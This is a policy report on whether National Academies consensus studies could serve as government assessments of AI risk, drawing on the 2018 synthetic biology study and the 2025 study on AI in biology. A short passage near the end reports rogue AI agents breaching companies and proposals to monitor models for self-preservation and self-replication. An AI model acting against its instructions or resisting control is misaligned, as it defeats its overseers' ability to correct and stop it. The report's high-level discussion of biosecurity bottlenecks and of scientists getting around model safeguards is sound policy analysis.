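# National Academies consensus studies as a model for government assessments of AI risk

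## What is a National Academies consensus study, and why propose one for AI?

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are three private American institutions that advise the federal government on scientific and technical questions, mainly through consensus studies. In a consensus study, a sponsor, usually a federal agency, pays for a committee of unpaid experts to answer a written question. The work typically takes six months to two years. Other experts then criticise the draft, and the Academies publish the final report as their own position. Past subjects include vaccine safety, forensic science and the Hubble Space Telescope.

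In 2018 the National Academies published a consensus study, funded by the Department of Defense, on the dangers of synthetic biology. It is the closest model for an official assessment of threats from artificial intelligence (AI). The Academies' 2025 report on AI in biology was meant to build on that study without duplicating it. The broader idea that governments should get authoritative assessments of AI risk from National Academies-style panels is easier to piece together from its parts than to trace to any one author. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how the panels work.

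### A private adviser that works by contract

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a body outside government with a duty to advise the nation on request. The engineering academy followed under the same charter in 1964, and the medical academy in 1970. Their members are scientists, engineers and doctors elected by their peers.

The charter does not pay for studies. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, federal agencies are the main source of funding, and state agencies, foundations, private sponsors and the Academies' endowment supply the rest. An agency can fund a review of its own work. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) contracted for the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), which examined how the CDC had studied and explained the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

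Congress sometimes initiates a study. The forum summary *National Academies Artificial Intelligence Impact Study on Workforce* describes a defense authorization act that directed the National Science Foundation to contract with the Academies for a study of AI's effect on the American workforce, with a report due in two years. Sponsors can also come from outside government. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, is supporting work on new biological threats that AI might make possible, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology*.

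### From the question to the published report

A consensus study begins with a statement of task, which sets out the questions that the committee must answer and may not go beyond. Academies staff and board members write it with the sponsor, and they settle the study's length and cost at the same time. The sponsor has more say at this stage than at any later one, but the executive committee of the Academies' governing board must approve the text. It often asks for changes and occasionally rejects a study. The National Academies also vet sponsors and have published a list of the work they will refuse, which includes studies that seem to have a foregone conclusion, that lack a sufficient evidence base, or that would require the Academies to make value judgments.

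Once the statement of task and the budget are final, the sponsor has no control over the conduct of the study, but a substantive change to a project already under way needs the agreement of every sponsor. A committee that discovers halfway through that it has the wrong question therefore cannot switch to a better one without their approval. The Academies are also cautious about such changes because a committee with the right balance for one task may be the wrong committee for another, according to a 2005 guide for committee members in the Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (the NRC, or National Research Council, was then the Academies' main operating arm).

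The Academies then appoint a committee, usually of 10 to 20 people. The sponsor may suggest members but not choose them. Staff gather suggestions widely and draw up a slate, the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves it provisionally, and the public can comment on the names. Members serve as individuals, even if they work for a company or a pressure group with a stake in the subject. The Academies look for the right mix of expertise and then, separately, for a reasonable balance of viewpoints. Approval becomes final only after the first meeting, where members discuss the committee's balance and their own interests.

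The committee, which has no laboratory, then gathers evidence by reading published research, hearing invited speakers and accepting written submissions from anyone. With few exceptions, its information-gathering meetings are open to the public, and material from outsiders goes into a file open to inspection. The sponsor can speak at this stage like any other witness. In the vaccine study, for example, officials explained how the CDC's safety office worked. The committee deliberates on its findings in private, expressly to keep out political, special-interest and sponsor influence, and the public gets only a brief summary with a list of the members present. A member who cannot accept the outcome has the right to publish a dissent.

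Report review is the last stage. The draft goes to a new group of experts whose names the committee does not learn until publication. The vaccine study had thirteen committee members and ten reviewers. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the draft answers the statement of task without exceeding it. They do not judge the draft by whether they agree with its findings. They check that the committee acknowledges uncertainty, identifies any conclusion that rests mainly on value judgments, and names an actor with the power to carry out each recommendation. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept it, and one or two outside monitors decide whether the responses are adequate.

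The sponsor is not allowed to see the report until this process is over, and it never gets to suggest changes. After publication, the text stays the same except for minor factual corrections soon after release. The Academies do not revise old reports as the science advances, though they may address the subject again in a new study.

### Conflicts of interest and the law

The Academies distinguish between a point of view and a conflict of interest. They expect committee members to hold views, even strong ones, and try to balance them. A conflict of interest is an interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect and that could significantly impair the person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Under this definition, a computer scientist who has warned for years that AI is dangerous has a point of view, while one who owns shares in an AI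 company that the committee's recommendations might help or hurt has a conflict.

A conflict of interest normally keeps a person off the committee. The Academies make exceptions in what they call rare situations, when they judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) called on the Academies to adopt stricter standards. The Academies' current policies, listed under *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence*, also cover committee members' independence from a study's sponsors.

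The Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates the outside committees from which agencies take advice. Neither this law nor the Freedom of Information Act applies to the Academies in the way it applies to agencies, so a journalist cannot use a Freedom of Information Act request to obtain a committee's drafts. In 1997, however, Congress added a section on the Academies to the advisory committee law. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* explains that a federal agency may not use advice from a committee that the Academy created under an agreement with an agency unless the work meets certain requirements. Some of these concern balance, conflicts of interest and public access. Another is that no agency or federal official may have managed or controlled the committee, so an agency that controlled its own panel would lose the right to use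 the panel's advice.

### Other products with the same name on the cover

A National Academies consensus study report records what the committee agreed in answer to its statement of task, usually with findings, conclusions and recommendations. Unlike some other publications that carry the Academies' name, it represents the institution's position on the question studied.

Workshop proceedings, by contrast, record what speakers said at an event, and the opinions in them are those of the individual speakers. Reviewers of proceedings even check for sentences that a reader might mistake for statements of consensus.

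A rapid expert consultation is closer to a consensus study, but a few authors write it on a narrow topic, the discussion is attributed to them, and it makes no policy recommendations. The Academies released one on AI in June 2026, *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). Three authors wrote it with money from a family philanthropic fund, and five outside experts reviewed it. It addressed large questions, such as whether AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, but its task excluded formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice (National Academies, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). Anyone who wants the Academies to recommend AI policy to a government therefore needs a consensus study, which takes longer.

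### The argument for using it on AI

People outside Washington also complain that AI policy lacks a trusted way to establish what experts think. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates three jobs that science does for policymakers: generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Research is plentiful. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Bommasani finds too few reputable mechanisms for synthesis, the best being the International Scientific Report on AI, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with the backing of 30 countries. No mechanism exists for forming consensus, according to Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS to fill that gap by drawing on lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

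The alternatives that Bommasani weighs are the International Scientific Report, the intergovernmental AI summits, other conferences and various advisory groups. The National Academies are not among them, which is a little surprising, since their job is to produce agreed findings for policymakers. But Bommasani uses "consensus" to mean general agreement among the experts in a field, whereas an Academies study produces agreement among perhaps fifteen experts, whom the institution chooses to represent the rest.

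The case for letting such a panel assess threats from AI rests on four premises:

1. The government has no authoritative assessment of the threats that AI poses.
2. A panel of outside experts can supply knowledge that the agencies lack.
3. The Academies' procedures make the panel's findings credible to parties who distrust one another.
4. The findings arrive in time to matter.

If all four hold, the government should commission consensus studies of AI threats, or build something that works the same way.

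Several bodies have argued for the first premise without drawing that conclusion. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out that AI companies and many governments had stressed the risk of biological misuse, but that there was still no government guidance on which risks threaten national security and most need testing for. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a federal process for assessing the most capable models. Its approach is largely voluntary and focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The benchmarks are classified, and a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set them and decides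 which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

That objection also supports the second premise, because it assumes that competent people exist outside the agencies. The Academies say they can enlist the country's foremost experts, without pay, and bring together disciplines that might not otherwise collaborate. An assessment of AI threats would need that collaboration, since few people understand both machine learning and, say, virology.

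The evidence for the third premise is the procedure itself: a sponsor that cannot change the draft, a committee with balanced views and disclosed interests, and reviewers whose anonymity lets them be blunt. Those who would have to believe the result include AI companies, security agencies and campaigners who suspect both. Bommasani asks for much the same qualities in any consensus process, which scientists must see as legitimate and which must be free of outside coercion if policymakers are to act on it. The fourth premise holds only if an answer that takes six months to two years still describes the technology when it appears, and the decision it was meant to inform is still open.

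### Who else could do the job

An older suggestion gives the work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* (October 2022), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to direct the GAO's science and technology team to assess the catastrophic risks of AI. The topics would include cyberattacks, misinformation, failures of critical infrastructure and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. The team already had technical staff and a mission to inform Congress, so the assessment would not require recruiting volunteers. But the GAO's view of AI needed updating, since a 2019 GAO article had called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

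Other proposals would place the work in or near the executive branch. Rep. Brad Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would create a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to watch AI systems for signs of self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold defense contracts and run secure facilities. They would test each model against the classified benchmarks and report whether it exceeds the threshold, at a cost of perhaps $30–75 million in the first year. An Academies committee could tell the government whether the benchmarks measure the right things, but someone else would have to run the tests.

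## How did the 2018 synthetic biology study work, and does its method fit AI?

Synthetic biology is a set of engineering techniques for modifying or creating living organisms. By 2016 experts disagreed about how dangerous it was. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, discussed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in that year's threat assessment, and two groups of government science advisers wrote that biotechnology presented a new and significant threat. Others argued that an attacker could do as much harm, more easily, with what already existed in nature. The Department of Defense and other biodefense agencies asked the National Academies for a realistic assessment, which was published in 2018 as *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

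### How the committee worked

The sponsor, the department's Chemical and Biological Defense Program, asked what security concerns about synthetic biology were on the horizon, over what time frames they would develop, and what the options were for mitigating them. Under the statement of task, the committee would first devise a framework, meaning a fixed set of things to consider about any possible misuse, publish it in a short interim report, and then apply it. The National Academies' project page (2018) lists a third phase, a classified workshop at which the committee would present its findings to biodefense officials and selected scientists. The committee considered harm to people but left out attacks on crops, livestock and the environment, and it did not weigh the dangers of synthetic biology against its benefits.

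The Academies appointed a 13-member committee chaired by Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan Medical School. Its members had expertise in synthetic biology, microbiology, bioinformatics, biosafety, public health and risk assessment. The Academies disclosed one conflict of interest, that of Patrick Boyle, who worked for the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They declared the conflict unavoidable because the committee needed his experience and they could find no available person with equivalent experience and no conflict, and they announced it on their website. They disclosed no conflict for Diane DiEuliis, who worked at the National Defense University, part of the department that sponsored the study. A panel on frontier AI would probably need exceptions like Boyle's more often, because so many of the experts work for a few companies.

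The committee deliberated from January 2017 to February 2018. It held seven meetings in Washington and in Irvine, California, and opened parts of three of them to the public. At the first, the sponsor explained what it wanted. Later speakers covered subjects such as DNA synthesis and military preparedness, and one of two public webinars included a talk on the Soviet biological weapons program. After the interim report came out in August 2017, the committee invited comments through an online survey.

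Fifteen reviewers then criticised the draft of the final report. Among them were Drew Endy of Stanford and Michael Jewett of Northwestern, who had addressed the committee as invited speakers, and David Walt of Harvard, who had been a committee member until he resigned in March 2017. The Academies released the report in June 2018, about 17 months after the first meeting.

### Four factors and a ranking

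The committee assessed capabilities, meaning things that somebody could do with synthetic biology. Its interim report had proposed assessing the technologies themselves, but a laboratory technique does no harm until somebody combines it with others for a purpose. Members collected the misuses that people had already raised and added some of their own, for a total of twelve. They were wary of red-teaming, a scenario method used by security analysts, because there are few real cases to learn from and an unlimited number of plots to invent.

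The National Academies committee examined each capability under four factors:

| Factor | What the committee considered | Concern is higher when |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use, rate of development, barriers to use, synergy with other technologies | The techniques are easy to use or improving fast |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, scope of casualties, predictability of results | An attacker could count on doing serious harm |
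| Requirements of actors | Access to expertise, access to resources, size of organisation needed | A few people with modest means could manage it |
| Potential for mitigation | Deterrence and prevention, recognising an attack, tracing the attacker, managing the consequences | Defenders would struggle to prevent, notice or contain it |

Members scored the capabilities on each factor without using numbers. They discussed one capability and placed it as a bar on a line running from low to high, then placed the next in relation to the first, and so on. A wide bar showed uncertainty, or a capability that covered very different cases. The bar for re-creating known pathogens was so wide that the committee split the capability into two, one for viruses and one for bacteria, which finished far apart in the final ranking. After placing the bars, members divided each line into five bands. "Medium" on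 one factor did not have to mean the same as "medium" on another.

The committee set the overall ranking by a further judgment rather than by adding up the factors, partly because the factors overlap. A technique that is easy to use also demands less expertise, so a simple sum would count that ease twice. Readers can therefore see the reasons for a capability's rank but cannot recalculate it. Three capabilities ranked highest. Two of them, re-creating known pathogenic viruses and making existing bacteria more dangerous, did so because the technology was so usable. The third, producing harmful biochemicals inside the body, did so because its novelty would make defense difficult.

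Human gene drives came last. A gene drive is a genetic element designed to pass from parent to child and spread a change through a population over time. Researchers have used gene drives in mosquitoes, which breed quickly, but humans reproduce so slowly that the committee estimated a drive would need thousands of years to spread through a human population. The committee rated the technology's usability as low, called the length of the human reproductive cycle an insurmountable constraint, and did not analyse the other three factors. Judgment has an advantage over arithmetic here, because averaging scores for all four factors could have hidden that constraint.

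For the other eleven capabilities, the committee made a table of the bottlenecks holding each one back and the developments that would ease them. The obstacle to tampering with the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, was that scientists did not understand it well enough, so the development to watch was better knowledge of how those microbes interact with their host. The committee shaded the developments that commercial investment was likely to speed up, which might arrive even if no attacker was working towards them.

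The committee also used the table in place of a direct answer to the sponsor's second question. It called its analysis "a snapshot in time" and thought it impossible to predict precisely when the bottlenecks would be overcome, so it offered signs to watch for instead of dates.

### What the ranking leaves out

The committee used no classified information and had no intelligence about adversaries. It defined a threat as an actor's capability and intent to cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. Without information about intent, it could estimate neither, so it used "concern" to describe the strength of its own opinion about potential misuse. A top ranking meant that members worried about that capability more than about the others on the list. The committee did not estimate the probability of an attack, and an attack using even the highest-ranked capability might have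 been very unlikely.

The 2018 study's committee insisted that the study was not a threat assessment, which matters if it is to be a model for authoritative assessments of AI threats. The committee noted only that the sponsor and others could later combine its assessment with classified information to assess vulnerabilities and risks. Because the study left out classified information, scientists without security clearances could take part in the discussion, and the Academies could publish the whole report.

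The study only partly answered the third question, about mitigation, for a similar reason. A full review of the government's defenses was outside its scope. The committee recommended that the department keep its existing strategies for chemical and biological defense, evaluate the systems that detect outbreaks, and look for better ways to manage emerging risks than lists of dangerous agents.

### What became of the framework

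There is little public evidence that the framework was used after the study, and it is unclear whether the Defense Department ever adopted it. An agency that combined it with intelligence information, as the committee suggested, would be unlikely to publish the result.

Researchers have applied the study's framework at least twice. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2018) used the interim version to assess a published experiment, and concluded that the technical demands would rule out several types of malicious actor. In *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024), DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger tried the framework on newer research, with case studies on the microbiome, materials that combine living and nonliving parts, and generative AI. DiEuliis and Imperiale had sat on the 2018 committee, and Berger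 worked for the Academies.

Their microbiome case shows how the bottleneck table helps in assessing a technology. Several knowledge gaps that the committee listed in 2018 had since closed, which could make the technology more usable. But most microbiome treatments lasted two weeks at best and needed high, consistent doses, so the barrier to use as a weapon could remain. DiEuliis and colleagues judged the framework probably sufficient for advances that affect conventional biological agents. They thought it might be of limited use for technologies that do not work with such agents and whose harms are economic or affect national security more broadly. Many of the harms that people fear from AI are of that kind.

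The ranking has also been used in a way the committee might not welcome. A 2023 review, *Safety risks and ethical governance of biomedical applications of synthetic biology*, lists the committee's top three capabilities as "imminent concerns." The committee had ranked them only relative to nine others, as things stood in 2018.

### The four factors applied to AI

The framework fits AI best in cases of misuse, where a person uses an AI model to cause harm, for instance to find a way into a hospital's computers. Such cases involve a technology, an attacker, a weapon of sorts and a defender, so all four factors apply.

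Usability of the technology needs the least adaptation, because ease of use, rate of development and synergy with other tools matter for AI as they do for biology. Relative ranking is a problem for AI, however. Most of the twelve capabilities in the 2018 study had their own bottlenecks, but a single general-purpose AI model can serve many capabilities, so one new release may ease many bottlenecks at once. If every capability on the list becomes more dangerous by the same amount, the order does not change, and a government that saw only the ranking would conclude that the risk had not changed. An AI panel would need some fixed points on its scale, such as tasks that a model either can or cannot complete.

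The "usability as a weapon" factor would need rewriting for AI. The committee treated large-scale production and delivery as important barriers, but software costs almost nothing to copy and travels over a network. Counting casualties is a sensible way to measure harm from disease, but much less so for fraud, stolen data or a bank that cannot process payments. Predictability would still be relevant, as would the committee's observation that an attacker who can try many times has less need of a reliable method, since repeating an attempt online takes little effort.

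In cases of misuse, AI most directly changes the requirements of actors. The committee counted missing expertise as a barrier, and also saw that an attacker who had to approach researchers for help might give himself away. An AI model that supplies the expertise removes both protections. The company that runs the model then has the best chance of noticing him, because it can see what he asks.

The study's approaches to mitigation and bottlenecks both apply to AI almost unchanged. Defenders against cyberattacks also try to deter and prevent them, recognise them, trace them and limit the damage. For bottlenecks, a panel could list what AI models cannot yet do, name the test results that would show a change, and tell the government what to prepare. The Academies' 2025 report on AI in biology took this idea further. In an AI version of the bottleneck table, though, nearly every row would have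 the shading that marks commercial investment.

The method fits badly when the AI system itself acts against its instructions. The 2018 committee defined actors as individuals or groups who may seek to carry out an attack, and it asked what expertise, resources and organisation they would need. An AI agent already has whatever expertise its training gave it. Its resources are the computers and accounts its operators let it use, plus any others it can reach. The organisation around it is a legitimate company. The committee asked these questions to distinguish what an amateur could do from what only a state could do, but they don't help make that distinction when the actor is an AI agent.

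The risk depends instead on whether the system will attempt something harmful and whether people can notice and stop it. The committee would call the first a question of intent, which the 2018 study left to the intelligence services. No intelligence service can recruit a source close to an unreleased AI model. The evidence of a model's intent comes from experiments on it and records of its behavior. The technical experts on the panel would be best able to interpret that evidence, so an AI committee would have to assess intent itself.

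The committee cared about tracing attacks partly because fear of prosecution or retaliation may deter an attacker. That fear may influence an AI company, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain the company's software.

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), rogue AI agents have already breached companies, and the White House completed its testing framework only weeks later. Tests of hacking ability can measure whether an agent is able to break into a network, but not how readily it would do so unasked. Rep. Sherman's bill, which proposes monitoring for self-preservation and self-replication, comes closer to addressing that second question.

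### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The 2018 committee could work without confidential information because the science it assessed was largely public. Members read the published literature and invited the researchers to speak. Companies hold much of the corresponding evidence on frontier AI, including unreleased models, internal test results and records of what users do. Government testing has not made this evidence public. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover all the frontier companies.

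Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on June 2, 2026, keeps more of the process secret. It instructs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Those partners get the model before its general release, a step that news reports often omit when they describe the government's access as 30 days before release. The order does not authorise any mandatory license or permit. Its testing provisions cover neither biological misuse nor systems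 that act against instructions.

The order did not classify the voluntary framework for cooperation with companies, and outsiders expected to see it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House would not reveal the final version's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who spoke to the outlet, reported that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks that determine which models it covers. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not disclose which companies were taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still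 unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. The 2018 committee solved a similar problem by describing misuses too generally to help anyone carry them out. That works for a ranking but less well for a benchmark, which consists of specific tasks, because outside experts who cannot see the tasks cannot judge whether they measure the right thing.

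The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would deal with this by bringing in the federally funded research centers. Because their outside work is restricted, these centers do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would provide a check on the NSA, but the public would still have to take the result on trust.

An Academies committee on AI could divide the work as the 2018 study did, with outside experts building the framework in public and cleared officials adding the secret information later. In 2018 that information concerned adversaries' intentions and the state of American defenses. For AI it would also include what the most advanced models can do, and without knowing that, a panel cannot apply even the first factor in its framework to those models.

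The alternative is to let the committee see the evidence. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so the government could include an outside panel. Members would need security clearances, and they could not publish all their reasons. Companies would also want confidentiality, whereas the 2018 committee made the material it received from outsiders available on request. A panel that followed the 2018 rules could assess models already on sale, but it would know little about those that companies were about to release.

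## Can such a study keep up with AI?

The closest thing to a trial of the proposal began on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. He gave the secretary of defense 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. The Defense Department sponsored the resulting consensus study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which the Academies released in March 2025.

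By then the order was no longer in force, because President Trump had revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The committee finished its work anyway, but most of the officials Biden had named as recipients had left the government.

### A narrow question

Biden had asked broadly how AI can increase biological risks, and mentioned models trained on biological data as one example. The statement of task narrowed the question to transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, though the committee chose to look at more local threats as well. It studied AI-enabled biological tools, meaning models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or organisms. It left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as a possible future way of operating the specialised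 tools. Like its 2018 predecessor, the committee used no classified information, and the National Academies did not intend the result to be a threat assessment.

The same order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the Academies were not the only ones working on the problem. Still, the 2025 study, the best precedent for an official study of AI threats, does not cover frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September 2026 report from Anthropic that working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models. Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. The study offers little help in judging how much such an episode matters.

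### What the committee found

The committee asked what AI adds to the abilities that people already have, and answered for three possible misuses:

- **Toxins and other biomolecules.** Available tools could already design and redesign toxins, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **More dangerous versions of existing pathogens.** Tools might be able to model a few specific features linked to virulence. Too little data and the complexity of the biology limited them.
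- **New viruses.** No available tool could design a virus "de novo," meaning from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. If the ability ever arrived, it would be the most significant way for AI to increase the risk of a pandemic.

The committee judged that AI helped most with ideas and designs. AI did not necessarily make designs easier to physically produce and test, though better automated laboratories might change that.

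The committee knew that these findings described a single moment. For the future, it recommended an if-then approach, in which the government names observable developments in advance and decides what each should trigger. Officials would start watching for a certain capability once somebody assembles a certain dataset, and for a certain use of that capability once it appears. For example, if researchers establish clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and their virulence, the government should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus," the government should assess the risk that someone will use it to develop a weapon.

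The approach depends on the idea that a model needs data to learn a new ability, so a new dataset should give some warning of that ability. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, praises the method because officials don't have to guess which capabilities will emerge or restrict useful research based on a guess.

One difficulty is that the committee wanted the strategy to include thresholds for action but left the agencies to set them. Another is that it urged the government to build large, public, AI-ready biological datasets for medicine and competitiveness, so an agency that followed all the advice would fund some of the developments it was supposed to treat as warnings.

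### How the findings aged

The finding on toxins has held up. The committee warned that AI-designed toxins might get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that in 2025 Microsoft showed some AI-generated toxic protein sequences did get through, which led to hurried software patches. The committee's attention to physical production also looks sensible. The Congressional Research Service reports that the White House released a policy on November 5, 2026, requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen orders and customers.

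The finding on new viruses was out of date after about six months. Science News Explores' *AI can now write working genetic instruction books from scratch* reports that on September 17, 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, announced that AI models had designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. All 16 are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026.

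Brian Hie, who led the research, had been the committee's consultant and had written the background paper on AI models that the National Academies printed as an appendix to the 2025 study. Consulting the right expert therefore did not make the finding last any longer.

Whether the new work overtakes the finding depends on the finding's wording. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the Academies' news release, states in one place that no tool could design a "completely new" virus and in another that none could design a "novel" one. The designed bacteriophages are more than 90 percent similar to known ones, so the first statement may still be true, but the second is out of date. *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac) reports that the models had learned from the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages, so the claim about data is also out of date, at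 least for bacteriophages.

The conclusion that mattered most to the sponsor was that AI tools could not yet be used to design and build a transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential. A virus that infects only *E. coli* does not refute that. The researchers had kept viruses that infect plants or animals out of the training data. Of the 285 designs they built, 16 worked, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still stressing that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design to know whether it is useful.

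Specialists were more concerned in 2026 than the committee had been. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in *Science*, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI "now exists" but the governance to steer it does not. They want the law to require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the physical bottlenecks as still important but weakening. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the first signs of a viral design capability would develop into a full capability.

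The committee can fairly reply that it wrote "currently" and asked the government to keep checking because it expected the answer to change. The study also gave good advice about what to watch for, since one of its triggers came close to describing the bacteriophage result six months in advance.

The if-then approach requires someone to monitor AI models. The committee gave that job to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed and reorganised in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's account of federal policy in November 2026 covers rules for risky experiments and for DNA suppliers, but doesn't mention if-then monitoring of AI models. The Defense Department may be doing some in secret. The committee also didn't define "predictably," so it is hard to tell whether 16 successes in 285 attempts, or about 6 percent, meets the trigger.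 Berke has the impression that American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act, which is roughly what the if-then approach was meant to prevent.

Readers also tend to forget that the report's findings describe AI at the time it was written. A week after publication, Alexander Titus, a member of the committee, wrote in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* that designing a functional, novel virus was "far beyond AI's current capabilities." The committee had formally found only that no tool could do it yet. In February 2026, nearly five months after the bacteriophage announcement, another University of Virginia commentary, *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, still presented the finding as a description of what AI can do today. The Academies do not revise published reports, so readers who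 check the original will find nothing there to correct that impression.

### Sixteen months in AI

About sixteen and a half months passed between Biden's order and the study's publication. The table shows the study's progress alongside some of the AI models released in the same period.

| Date | The study | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | Biden orders the study | OpenAI releases GPT-4 Turbo; Google releases its first Gemini models |
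| February–March 2024 | The Defense Department's deadline for signing a contract falls on February 27 | Arc Institute and Stanford researchers release Evo, a model trained on genomes; Anthropic releases Claude 3 |
| May–June 2024 | The sponsors brief the committee on June 21 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o; Google DeepMind announces AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together; Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
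| August–October 2024 | The committee holds three public meetings | OpenAI releases o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order on January 20 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open reasoning model, on the same day |
| February–March 2025 | The Academies publish the study | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet; OpenAI releases GPT-4.5; Arc Institute and its partners release Evo 2 |

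Nearly eight of those months passed before the sponsors briefed the committee. The report came out less than nine months after the briefing, about half the time the 2018 committee took from its first meeting to publication. Much of the delay therefore came from setting up the study, and faster writing would not have removed it. Committees can also write faster, as the Academies showed in 2025 when they finished a consensus study on climate science within two months.

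Most of the releases in the table did little to undermine the 2025 findings, because the committee had excluded general-purpose models. The exception is Evo 2, which came out a few weeks before the study. Hie's team used it with the original Evo to design the bacteriophages. A consensus study of frontier AI would not be protected by a narrow scope. Between hearing their first witnesses and signing off on a draft, its members would have seen several companies release their first reasoning models.

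The Academies' study of AI and the workforce was even slower. The defense act that called for it became law at the start of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The act asked for the study within two years, but the report is dated 2025.

### Three authors instead of a committee

The rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity, published on June 24, 2026, avoided part of this delay. The family fund that paid for it supports a permanent rapid-response program at the Academies, so the Academies did not have to negotiate a contract with a federal agency first.

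The Academies' project page gives no start date, so it is hard to establish how quickly the work was done. The statement of task refers to Academies studies from 2025. Nadya Bliss, one of the three authors, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* that the work was in progress when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and at first restricted access to it because of what it could do. The work must therefore have taken at least about two months, and it may have taken much longer.

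The authors expect AI to favor attackers at first. Attackers can use it to find weaknesses, write exploits and deceive victims in fewer, quicker steps, while defenders have to coordinate across many systems and teams, which is harder to speed up. In the longer run, the authors think defenders could gain the advantage, because they can see their entire networks and could have AI check and repair them continuously. Limiting access to the best models may give defenders some time, but the authors doubt the limits will last as similar abilities spread around the world. They also found no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defense, which makes any forecast of the balance between them less certain.

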